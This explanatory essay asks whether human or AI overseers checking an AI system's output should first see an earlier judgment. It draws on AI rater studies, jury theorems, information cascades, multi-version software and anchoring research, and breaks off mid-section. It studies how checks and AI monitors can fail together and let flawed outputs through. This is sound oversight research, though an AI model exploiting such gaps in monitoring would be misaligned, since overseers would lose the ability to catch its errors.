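# Does Showing Overseers Earlier Judgments Undermine Independent Human Oversight of AI?

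## Review in sequence and what independence means

Human oversight of AI usually means that a person checks an AI system's output and has the power to overrule it. Much of the law on automated decisions depends on that check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "the safeguard every regime relies on", citing the EU's data protection and AI rules among others. In practice, another judge, human or machine, has often already decided the case. The overseer, meaning the person or AI system that checks the case afterwards, may or may not see that decision.

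*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which an AI rater is trained to check single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The AI rater splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and rates the sentence's accuracy. Suppose the sentence gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and the AI rater marks it "accurate". That label is the first judgment, which a human rater then has to confirm or correct.

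In blind review, the human decides about the bridge without seeing the AI rater's label. In informed review, the human sees that label before or while deciding. In staged review, the human records a label, then sees the AI rater's, and may change the answer. Staged review therefore produces two human labels, only the first of which was recorded before the human saw the AI's.

The practice of showing reviewers earlier judgments predates AI. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and the software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second by showing only the word "Entered". Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found that the second reader worked blind for 34.2% of the 1.1 million women in their data. Even then, the second reader could look up the first opinion in the paper notes, though few would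 have had the time. European guidelines used to recommend hiding the first opinion, but by the time the paper was written, they recommended it only in research.

Some current AI evaluations use staged review. *RITE* (2026) tests how shopping agents cope when their software tools fail without warning. Three people labelled each of 100 agent runs, and the interface locked their labels before showing them the automatic labels and rationales. The study relies mainly on the locked labels for validation because the rationales may have influenced the labels people gave after seeing them.

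### What there is to see

"Seeing the first judgment" can mean several things. The verdict is the label alone. A confidence score measures how firmly the first judge holds that verdict. Jain and colleagues calculated it by running their AI rater fifty times on each sentence and taking the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common label. The reasoning is the claim-by-claim explanation, and the evidence is the set of quotations and search results. Jain and colleagues showed human raters different combinations of these, and the combination affected the results.

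The AI rater's label, explanation and evidence are hard to separate. An explanation of why the bridge claim holds up reveals the label in its first line. Raw evidence can also steer the human, even though it seems more neutral, because the AI rater chose which pages to quote. A human who sees only a quotation giving the year 1932 has not seen the label, but is still looking at the passage the AI rater chose.

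### Two senses of independence

People who praise an independent second opinion may mean either of two things. Procedural independence means that the first judgment did not influence the overseer. Statistical independence means that the two judges' errors coincide no more often than chance would produce, given each judge's error rate. If each judge errs on one case in ten, statistically independent errors would coincide on about one case in a hundred.

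Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, describe this distinction as one between causal and probabilistic dependence. They add that two competent raters will often agree simply because both track the truth, so a correlation between their labels is not in itself a problem. The test therefore has to hold the truth fixed, for example by checking whether, among false sentences, the human is more likely to have erred when the AI rater erred.

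A human and an AI rater may make the same mistake even if neither sees the other's judgment. Suppose a bridge was finished in 1932 and opened in 1933, but a widely copied web page swaps the dates. The AI and a human working blind, without seeing the AI's answer, could both rely on that page. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this kind of shared influence a common cause, and it limits how much accuracy extra blind raters can add. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem says that if independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version, which allows for misleading evidence, that chance approaches only the share of problems on which individuals tend to be right. If the evidence misleads people on one question in ten, no number of blind raters will raise the majority's accuracy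 above 90%.

The classic demonstration comes from software. Engineers had hoped to make systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They used 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program was right on more than 99% of a million test cases, but on 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 127 such cases, roughly a tenth as many. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which breaks down when a computer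 works with limited precision.

Procedural independence therefore held about as well as anyone could arrange, but statistical independence failed badly. The experiment covered one problem and used student programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that its results applied more widely. Their question has returned because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an analysis of AI assurance in public services, similarly cautions that because its test configurations all came from one model family, their agreement "is not independent evidence".

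The reverse case, influence without shared error, sounds impossible. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, constructed one. Estlund's example has two voters who lean towards an opinion leader; put an AI rater in the leader's place and two human raters in the voters'. The AI is right 80% of the time and each human 60%. Each human matches the AI's answer 60% of the time, a little above the 56% that would occur if they ignored it. Out of 100 cases, the outcomes fall like this:

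| | Both humans right | One right, one wrong | Both humans wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 26 | 48 | 6 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All 100 cases | 36 | 48 | 16 |

The bottom row is exactly what two unconnected raters, each 60% accurate, would produce (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and so on). Both humans rely on the AI, yet their errors are independent of each other.

The example depends on two effects that happen to cancel. When the AI is wrong, the two humans are either both right or both wrong, and when it is right, they disagree more often than they would by chance. Nothing in an ordinary review process would make these effects cancel. Each human's errors also remain tied to the AI's, since a human is right in 62.5% of the cases where the AI is right and in 50% of those where it is wrong. Estlund's own contrasting case is less reassuring, because two voters who always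 follow a leader with 70% accuracy are right together and wrong together every time. The first example does show that influence alone doesn't determine whether errors are statistically independent, so someone has to measure how the errors are distributed.

### Anchoring, bias and good sense

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a value or verdict seen beforehand. In the original experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

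In a second test, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The likely anchor was the student's own partial calculation. This raises a problem for staged review, because the overseer's recorded first answer could also act as an anchor.

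AI overseers may be prone to something similar. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that when an AI system assessed many review comments on the same scientific paper within one conversation, its early assessments shaped later ones. On one paper, the system rated three comments about the same concern "significant" with nearly identical reasoning, while experts chose a lower grade. That alone is weak evidence of influence, because similar comments should get similar ratings. The system's ratings on another paper are stronger evidence, because it seems to have decided early that reproducibility was important and then rated many different comments higher for that reason.

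An AI rater's label carries information about the answer being judged, unlike the wheel spin used to anchor people's estimates about the United Nations, so it is hard to tell why a human rater switches from "inaccurate" to "accurate" after seeing the label. Anchoring is one possible explanation, and automation bias is another. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to assume that machine-generated solutions are correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. It depends on the source being a machine, whereas an anchor can come from anywhere. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes, acts later, while the overseer looks for evidence. In one of Recchia and colleagues' studies, people grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, including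 answers that were wrong. Either confirmation bias or misleading web pages would explain this.

Or the human may simply have been sensible. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is right. Write *a* for the AI rater's accuracy and *h* for the human's. If their errors are statistically independent, the chance that the AI is the one in the right is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

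Over all the sentences that Jain and colleagues tested, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and a single unaided human 75.1%. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is therefore about 70%, and a human who knows nothing else should switch to its answer. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while single unaided humans in a later round were right 69.3% of the time. On those sentences the chance is about 40%, and the human should usually keep their own answer. Reasonable updating depends on how reliable the source is, so a rater who defers equally in both situations is not updating.

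Researchers cannot see any of this from the final label, so they need a comparison. Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance by checking whether, on cases the AI got wrong, humans who saw its output did worse than humans who worked alone. Under-reliance is the rate at which humans still answer wrongly when the AI is right. An organisation that shows the AI's label to everyone cannot measure over-reliance this way, because it has no unaided raters for comparison.

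Besides being accurate, a human rater should provide evidence about whether the AI is right. A rater who copies the AI's label every time would score 87.7%, well above the 75.1% scored by people working alone, and would be making no error of reasoning if the AI's label were the only information available. But that rater's agreement would be worthless as evidence, because it would come whether or not the AI was right. This matters in practice when agreement closes a case. In English breast screening, images go to a third reader or a panel for arbitration if the first two readers disagree, so a second reader who goes along with the first usually prevents any further review.

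### Where AI oversight takes this form

Data labelling is probably the most common setting. *DALL* (2026), which describes a labelling system, observes that people increasingly validate or correct a language model's labels instead of writing their own, and it warns of automation bias. Assisted rating of model outputs, as with the bridge, is similar, except that the person judges an AI system's answer rather than raw data and sees a second AI system's opinion of that answer.

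When an AI monitor raises an alert about another AI system, the human investigator can hardly be blind to that first judgment, because the alert is why the case was opened. The monitor also makes a judgment when it raises no alert, and nobody opens those cases. *Beyond accuracy* makes the general point that oversight depends partly on "which outputs reach reviewers". An organisation that wanted blind review would have to mix unflagged cases with flagged ones and hide which were which.

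Blinding is even harder when an external reviewer assesses a developer's written argument that a model is safe enough to release. The reviewer receives the developer's verdict, reasoning and selection of evidence together, and the verdict is the claim under review. The reviewer could come closest to working blind by forming a view from the raw test results before reading the argument.

Some people would hide the first judgment from the overseer because they think the overseer's agreement counts as fresh evidence only if it is uninfluenced. Others would show it, arguing that it is information, often better than the overseer's own, and that withholding it reduces accuracy. Supporters of staged review think the overseer can safely see the first judgment after recording an unaided answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists staged review among the known remedies.

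## The case for hiding the earlier judgment

A second check on a case costs roughly as much as the first. Software engineers faced the same expense when they had several teams write the same program. Shape of Code points out that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one. The second check is worth the money if it catches errors the first one missed, which it can do only where the two judges err differently. But an overseer who has seen the first judgment is more likely to repeat its errors, so an organisation that wants value from a second check should hide the first judgment from the overseer.

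Few people would dispute the premise of this argument for blind review, that a check that never catches anything new is hard to justify, except perhaps as a deterrent. The harder questions are how much damage it does when errors coincide, why a sensible overseer would repeat someone else's error, and whether hiding the first judgment prevents that.

### When both checks miss

Suppose an AI system produces some flawed outputs. A first check misses a share *p*₁ of them, a second check misses a share *p*₂, and a flawed output gets through only if both checks miss it. Write ρ for the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 when the misses coincide only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same outputs. The share of flawed outputs that gets through is

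*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the share that would get through if misses were independent. The second follows from the definition of correlation. If each miss is scored as 1 and each catch as 0, the correlation is the share of joint misses minus *p*₁*p*₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which is the square root in the formula.

If each check misses 20%, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. Out of 1,000 flawed outputs, the first check misses 200, and the second deals with those 200 as follows:

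| ρ | Caught by the second check | Missed by both | Share of all flawed outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 20% |

On its own, the second check catches 80% of flawed outputs in every row. An organisation that tracked only the overseer's accuracy could not tell whether the check was removing four-fifths of the remaining errors or none of them.

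Seeing the first judgment can even make an overseer more accurate but less useful. Suppose it cuts the overseer's miss rate from 20% to 15% but raises ρ from 0 to 0.5. About 10% of flawed outputs then get through, compared with 4% under blind review. In this example, a ρ of just 0.07 would cancel the benefit of the lower miss rate.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which hiding makes more common. If either check can block an output and each wrongly blocks 10% of sound ones, two checks with independent errors together block 19% of sound outputs, while two with identical errors block only 10%. Someone has to resolve the extra disputes, so the case for hiding is strongest where a missed flaw does much more harm than an unnecessary arbitration.

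### What a panel of judges is worth

The best-known argument for adding independent judges is Condorcet's jury theorem. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), independent voters all have the same better-than-even chance of being right. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty by the law of large numbers. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the share of correct votes in a big enough group settles close to 70%, so it almost never falls below half.

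Correlated errors slow this down and eventually stop it. If *n* judges are equally error-prone and any two of them have errors correlated at ρ, their average error varies as much from case to case as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

fully independent judges. This is the effective number of judges. Ten judges with ρ = 0.2 are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6. Adding more helps surprisingly little, since a hundred such judges are worth 4.8. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, notes that the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 5.

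If seeing one another's verdicts raised the ten judges' correlation to 0.5, they would be worth 1.8 independent judges, while the organisation would still be paying for ten. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that this effective number summarises lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges.

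### How a line of sensible reviewers goes wrong

Nothing so far explains why seeing a verdict should raise ρ, and Estlund's example of the two voters and their opinion leader showed that influence doesn't have to make errors coincide. Anchoring and automation bias would be reasons to expect a rise, but an organisation might hope to train away both failings. Two economics papers from 1992 gave a reason that is more troubling because the people in their models reason perfectly.

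*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. They all know that the odds are 51 to 49 that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she follows the original odds and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

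Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their definition, an informational cascade begins when it is best for someone who has seen earlier choices to follow them regardless of their own information.

Suppose reviewers take turns deciding whether an AI system's output is safe, and half of all outputs are safe. Each reviewer examines the output and forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others' impressions. Each also sees the earlier verdicts, but not the impressions behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, reviewers follow their own impression, as in Banerjee's model.

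The first reviewer thinks the output is safe and records "safe". The second reviewer can infer this from the verdict. If she agrees, she records "safe" too. If her impression is the opposite, the two impressions cancel out, and she follows her own and records "unsafe". Anyone who reads the first two verdicts therefore knows both impressions.

Now suppose both verdicts are "safe" and the third reviewer thinks the output is unsafe. Each impression of safety multiplies the odds that the output is safe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each contrary impression multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from even odds, the third reviewer gets

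7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3,

which is a 70% chance that the output is safe. Her best answer is "safe", despite what she saw for herself. Had she thought the output was safe, she would of course have given the same answer. Her verdict therefore tells the fourth reviewer nothing. The fourth has two informative verdicts and one private impression, exactly as the third did, and does the same, as does everyone after that. Fifty "safe" verdicts in a row would contain the evidence of two people.

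The first two reviewers are both right on 49% of outputs and both wrong on 9%. They disagree on the other 42%, so their verdicts cancel and the next two reviewers start afresh. A cascade is therefore right 0.49/0.58 of the time, or just over 84%, however long it runs. The next table compares the last reviewer in such a line with a majority vote among the same number of blind reviewers.

| Number of reviewers | Last reviewer in an open line | Majority of blind reviewers |
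|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| 11 | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| 101 | 84.5% | over 99.99% |

The result depends on how people break ties. In the original model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people who are indifferent toss a coin, so two matching verdicts may reflect one person's impression and another's coin toss. A long line of people then reaches only about 75% accuracy.

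The table also shows that seeing earlier judgments does little damage when the line of reviewers is short. Three reviewers do exactly as well when they see earlier judgments as when they don't, and five do almost as well. Banerjee notes that with only two people, his model produces no avoidable loss. Much AI oversight consists of one AI judgment and one human check, so cascades might seem irrelevant to it.

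Information cascades also arise when the first judge is more accurate than the second. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), calls this more accurate first judge a fashion leader. Even a slight advantage in accuracy is enough to make the second judge defer, and everyone after that defers too, so the final verdict reflects only the first judge's evidence. The AI rater that Jain and colleagues tested fits this description well, because it was more accurate on average than a single unaided human.

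According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the juniors spoke before they knew what the most respected judges thought. Some present-day courts, including those of the US Navy, do something similar, according to the 2021 review. The review also cites research finding that transplant patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

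Banerjee calls the underlying problem the "herd externality". A reviewer who follows the crowd improves her own chance of being right but deprives everyone after her of what she saw. Blind review preserves that information for later reviewers, though it makes her own judgment less likely to be right. Banerjee thought that people who didn't yet know their places in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Once enough independent verdicts exist, later people benefit from seeing them, so the argument supports some blind judgments early on and allows informed ones later.

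Cascades also depend on people seeing only yes-or-no verdicts. If reviewers could see one another's private impressions, the evidence would keep accumulating, and late reviewers would almost certainly be right. Graded answers can have much the same effect. If a reviewer reports a 70% chance of safety when she would otherwise have reported 93%, others can see her doubt, even though both figures amount to "safe". The models are therefore a stronger argument against passing on only a label than against sharing evidence or calibrated probabilities.

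People also follow others less than the models predict. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 laboratory experiments of this kind. A perfectly rational player would abandon a private signal as soon as it was more likely wrong than right, but the average player kept to it until the odds against it passed two to one. The third reviewer in the example faces odds of 7 to 3 against her own impression, just above that threshold. If impressions were right 60% of the time, the odds would be 3 to 2, and the average player would stick with her own view.

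Such stubbornness cost the players money, but it would have helped anyone who came after them. The 2021 review likewise notes that overconfident people's choices reveal what they privately know. This weakens the claim that seeing earlier verdicts makes errors coincide, at least when those verdicts come from peers whose reliability everyone knows. Overseers seldom know the first judge's reliability that precisely, and anchoring or automation bias may pull them toward the first judge's verdict. We can't tell from the models which effect is stronger, so experiments on real reviewers, such as a trial of pathologists' second opinions, carry more weight.

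### What agreement can measure

Blind review also helps estimate how often judges are wrong when nobody knows the right answers, even if it never catches an extra error. The estimate comes from how often two blind judges disagree. Suppose each judge errs on a share *e* of yes-or-no cases, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of cases. If they disagree on 32% of cases, and are right more often than not, then *e* is 20%.

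If the second judge instead sees the first verdict, copies it in three cases out of four and works alone on the rest, both judges still err 20% of the time, because a copied verdict is wrong as often as the original. But they now disagree on only 8% of cases, so the same calculation puts their error rate at about 4%, roughly a fifth of the true rate. Both judges are now wrong on 16% of cases, up from 4%, and nobody catches those errors.

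The verdicts alone don't show whether two judges agree because both are accurate or because one copied the other. Two excellent judges who work separately could disagree on 8% of cases, and so could two mediocre judges if one sometimes copies the other. When an overseer has seen the first judgment, the rate of agreement therefore can't be used to estimate either judge's error rate unless someone also knows how often the overseer copied.

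Software engineers made a version of this mistake without any copying. Knight and Leveson describe a proposal to make testing safety-critical programs cheaper by running two versions on many cases and treating the output as correct whenever they agree, which avoids having to work out the right answers. Two earlier experiments on multi-version programming had relied on the assumption that matching outputs were correct, so an error that both versions made could have passed as a correct answer. Knight and Leveson instead compared their 27 programs with a separate reference program that had already gone through several million test cases.

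So blinding is necessary for this kind of estimate, but it isn't sufficient. If two blind judges each err 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 16% of cases, and the calculation gives an error rate of about 9%. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples with known answers, which an organisation can use to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. The organisation could also use known answers to measure how well an overseer performs after seeing the first judgment, but this wouldn't show how well the same person performs alone.

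### Separate work and shared errors

The weakest premise in the argument is that judges who work separately will make independent errors. Engineers have relied heavily on this premise. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, on which two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. This protects the aircraft against an error in one program, but if both programs make the same error, their outputs match and the system stays connected.

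In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, shared failures were about ten times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently. One program written at the University of Virginia failed on 323 of the million test cases. A program written at the University of California, Irvine, failed on all 323 of those and on 613 others. If these two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same case. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59, although the two programmers worked on opposite sides of the United States.

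Programs written at different universities still shared faults, and experience did not prevent this. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, programmers had to test whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

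Knight and Leveson offer two explanations that carry over to the oversight of AI. Some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers on a questionnaire about which parts had given them the most trouble. Or perhaps compilers and routine tests catch the unusual mistakes, so the common ones make up more of what is left. If the second explanation also holds for review, the flawed outputs that pass a first check will have a higher share of flaws that are hard for anyone to see. The second overseer will then do worse on them than on flawed outputs in general, even without seeing the first judgment.

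Some supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. But the burden of proof probably lies with whoever assumes independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could confirm independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

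The reply to the case for hiding is therefore that blinding removes only one cause of correlation. Two blinded judges can still trust the same wrong web page, as in the bridge example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists shared concepts and methods, and even a noisy or overheated room. If one judge errs, it is more likely that something misleading was at work and that the others erred too. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that this affects every courtroom, since all the jurors hear the same case. An overseer who reads the same transcript as the AI judge is in much the same position as a second juror.

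This reply reduces the benefit we should expect from hiding the first judgment. In the earlier example of two checks that each miss 20% of flawed outputs, 12% get through both if shared causes already produce a ρ of 0.5 under blind review, and 16% get through if exposure raises ρ to 0.75. Hiding the first judgment would then lower the share that gets through by four percentage points. That may well be worth having, but someone who assumed that blind checks err independently would have expected a reduction of twelve. Knight and Leveson drew a similarly measured conclusion about software. They said that a system built from multiple versions may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that the extra versions are useless.

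The remaining correlation needs other remedies, and superficial variety isn't one of them. In one earlier experiment, programmers worked from specifications in three different specification languages, but the same person had written them all. Knight and Leveson call that independence "syntactic only". They point out that hardware engineers look for ways components could fail together and change the design to make those failures less likely, rather than relying on separate designs to prevent them. An overseer of an AI system could apply the same approach by searching for evidence afresh instead of relying on the passages the AI quoted.

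## The case for showing the earlier judgment

Blind review withholds an earlier judge's verdict from the overseer. If that judge is competent, the verdict is evidence about the right answer. Supporters of informed review think that ignoring a colleague's diagnosis is much the same mistake as ignoring a blood test because a colleague ordered it. Seeing the verdict also looks safe for a sensible overseer who knows how reliable the first judge is. She can always disregard it, so she should expect to do at least as well with the verdict as without it.

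### A more accurate decision that adds no information

Suppose half of an AI system's outputs are safe. A first judge classifies 90% of them correctly, a second judge classifies 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. If the first judge calls an output safe, the odds that it is safe are 9 to 1. If the second judge thinks it is unsafe, she multiplies those odds by 3/7 and gets 27 to 7, a 79% chance that it is safe. If she also thinks it is safe, the chance rises to 95%. Her best answer is "safe" in both cases. The same reasoning applies when the first verdict is "unsafe", so she should always adopt the first verdict, which raises her accuracy from 70% to 90%.

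Her mistakes fall from 30 per hundred outputs to 10, which is a large improvement for anyone affected by her decision. But this is a cascade of two people, so a third party who already knows the first verdict learns nothing from hers, and the organisation could have had the same 90% accuracy without employing her.

Had she worked blind, her verdicts would have divided 100 outputs like this:

| | First judge right | First judge wrong | Total |
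|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge agrees | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Second judge disagrees | 27 | 7 | 34 |

The first judge is wrong on fewer than 5% of the outputs where the two judges agree, and on more than 20% of those where they disagree. So the second judge's blind verdicts show where the first judge's errors are likely to be, even though she is the weaker judge. An arbiter who decides 90% of the disputed cases correctly would bring overall accuracy to 93.6%. An arbiter who is right on less than 79% of them would do worse than accepting the first verdict every time, and disputed cases are probably harder than most.

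The accuracy of the final decision is therefore different from the information that a check adds, and an arrangement can improve one while destroying the other. Accuracy is what matters when the second judge's decision takes effect and nobody looks at the case again. But if her agreement closes the case, or is used to help argue that the AI system is safe, someone is relying on the information her check adds.

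She could supply both by reporting a probability, which also works against cascades, or by adding a note such as "I would have said unsafe". Informed review loses this information only when the form has no place to record it.

In this example, seeing the first verdict can never make the second judge better than the first. That changes if her reliability varies and she knows when it is high. Suppose she is right 98% of the time on a fifth of the outputs, perhaps because they concern her own field, and 63% of the time on the rest. Her average is still 70%. If she trusts herself on that fifth and follows the first judge elsewhere, she reaches 91.6%, which is better than either judge alone. She overturns only about 2% of the first judge's verdicts, but she is right in 84% of those cases, so a third party does learn something from them.

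Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use the same comparison to measure how well people work with AI advice. Their baseline is the score of the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. Their upper limit is the score of a perfectly rational person who sees the case and both recommendations and picks one. The gap between these scores is the most that choosing between the recommendations could add. It is zero in the first version of the example and 1.6 percentage points in the second.

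Guo and colleagues also split an overseer's shortfall into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other from following it on the wrong cases, even if she follows it the right number of times. An organisation that tracks only how often its overseers overrule the AI will miss the second.

### People who correct earlier entries

Wikipedia uses something close to informed review. A contributor sees the current version of an entry and either changes it or leaves it alone. Mayer and Heck (2022) named this process in *Sequential collaboration* and studied it with chains of four or six people, who answered numerical general-knowledge questions or placed European cities on a map. Each person saw only the latest answer and did not know their own place in the chain or how often the answer had changed.

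As the chains went on, people changed the answers less often and by smaller amounts, and the answers became more accurate. Mayer and Heck (2025), in *Modeling dependent group judgments*, report that the final answers were about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent answers, and sometimes more accurate. Averaging independent estimates is a demanding standard because individual errors tend to cancel out, so a chain that matches it has lost little accuracy by letting people see earlier answers.

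The freedom to leave an answer alone seems to explain part of this. An average counts a novice's guess about the location of Rome as much as an expert's. In a chain, the novice can leave the expert's answer unchanged, which in effect gives the expert full weight. *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration* (Mayer, Broß and Heck, 2023) tested this idea in three experiments that either measured people's knowledge or trained their skill. Participants with more expertise changed answers more often, improved them more, and had more influence on the chains' final answers, without anyone having to identify them as experts in advance.

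*Opting out in computer-supported sequential collaboration* (Mayer, Heck and Kimmerle, 2025) tested the effect of removing the freedom to abstain. People who saw an earlier answer and could leave it unchanged gave the most accurate answers, followed by those who saw one but had to give their own, and then by those who worked independently. Seeing the earlier answer and being able to abstain therefore both helped. But the study compared individual answers, so it doesn't show that a chain of successive answers is more accurate than an average of independent ones.

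Abstaining works only if people know the limits of their own knowledge. It also works better when people can recognise a right answer once they see it, as they often can with a city's position on a map. Mayer, Broß and Heck restricted their predictions to tasks of that kind, because expertise may help a group less when the question is largely subjective. Sequential collaboration is well suited to checking whether a sentence gives the right year for a bridge, but poorly suited to judging whether a chatbot's reply is condescending.

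People who revise earlier answers don't seem to simply defer to the status of whoever gave them. In *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration*, Mayer and Kimmerle (2025) told participants that the previous answer came from an expert or from a novice, and in four of their five experiments these labels made no significant difference. In the largest experiment, with 878 people, participants changed 51% of the supposed experts' answers and 63% of the supposed novices'. The labels' effect on how far participants moved the answers was smaller than the dot marking the city on the map. The accuracy of the earlier answer and the participants' own knowledge mattered more. All the supposed earlier contributors were people, so the experiments don't show how participants would have treated an AI system's answers.

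An unchanged answer is ambiguous, which is a problem for oversight. Someone who leaves Rome where it is may have recognised the right spot or may have no idea where Rome is. If five people in turn leave an AI rater's label unchanged, a manager could easily count five confirmations when all five people might have abstained. An organisation that lets overseers abstain should record "checked and agreed" separately from "no opinion".

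### Attention, time and training

Informed review also lets an overseer use the first judge's notes to start with the doubtful points, instead of spreading her effort over the whole case. If the AI rater marks the sentence about the bridge "accurate" but its notes list only one web page supporting the year, the human knows to check the year.

Recchia and colleagues' first study gives this argument partial support. Their 192 participants answered difficult questions with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time. The researchers had half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. However, a first judge can flag only the doubts that occurred to it, so an overseer who follows the flags may spend less time on the parts it didn't flag.

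Showing the earlier judgment may not save time, even though confirming an answer should be quicker than producing one. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists took about 4% longer per patient when they saw an AI system's predictions, which gave them one more thing to read and think about.

Bigger savings come from using the first judgment to decide which cases need a human. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI rater's label whenever its confidence was above 62% and took human labels for the remaining 15% of sentences. The combined labels were 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater alone, even though the humans never saw the AI's labels.

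That result exposes a gap in the case for showing the earlier judgment. If the first judgment is evidence, someone should use it, but it doesn't follow that the overseer should see it. An organisation can collect two blind judgments and combine them afterwards, either by a formula or by choosing the more reliable judge for each case. Supporters of informed review need to show that the overseer would combine the evidence better than these methods do, or at least much more cheaply.

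The third reason to show the earlier judgment is that it can train novices. A novice who sees an experienced judge's verdict and reasoning learns what to look for, which they would otherwise have to discover alone. But the benefit may not last. Jain and colleagues found that as their raters gained practice, help that included the AI's own conclusions began to make them less accurate.

### How people weigh another opinion

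In the usual experiment on advice-taking, a participant answers a question, sees someone else's answer and then gives a final one. People typically move less toward the other answer than they should, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. If you guess that a jar holds 300 sweets and an equally good judge guesses 400, your best revised estimate is 350, but you might move only to 320. In sequential collaboration, where people answer in a chain, they instead rely heavily on the answer they see. Rebholz and colleagues, whose reanalysis Mayer and Heck describe, suspect that this is because people in a chain can opt out of answering. People in a chain also see the earlier answer before giving their own.

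In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 160 photographs of faces to each of 377 people and asked how likely it was that the person in each photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI system's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. On average, they moved their estimates seven percentage points towards the recommendation.

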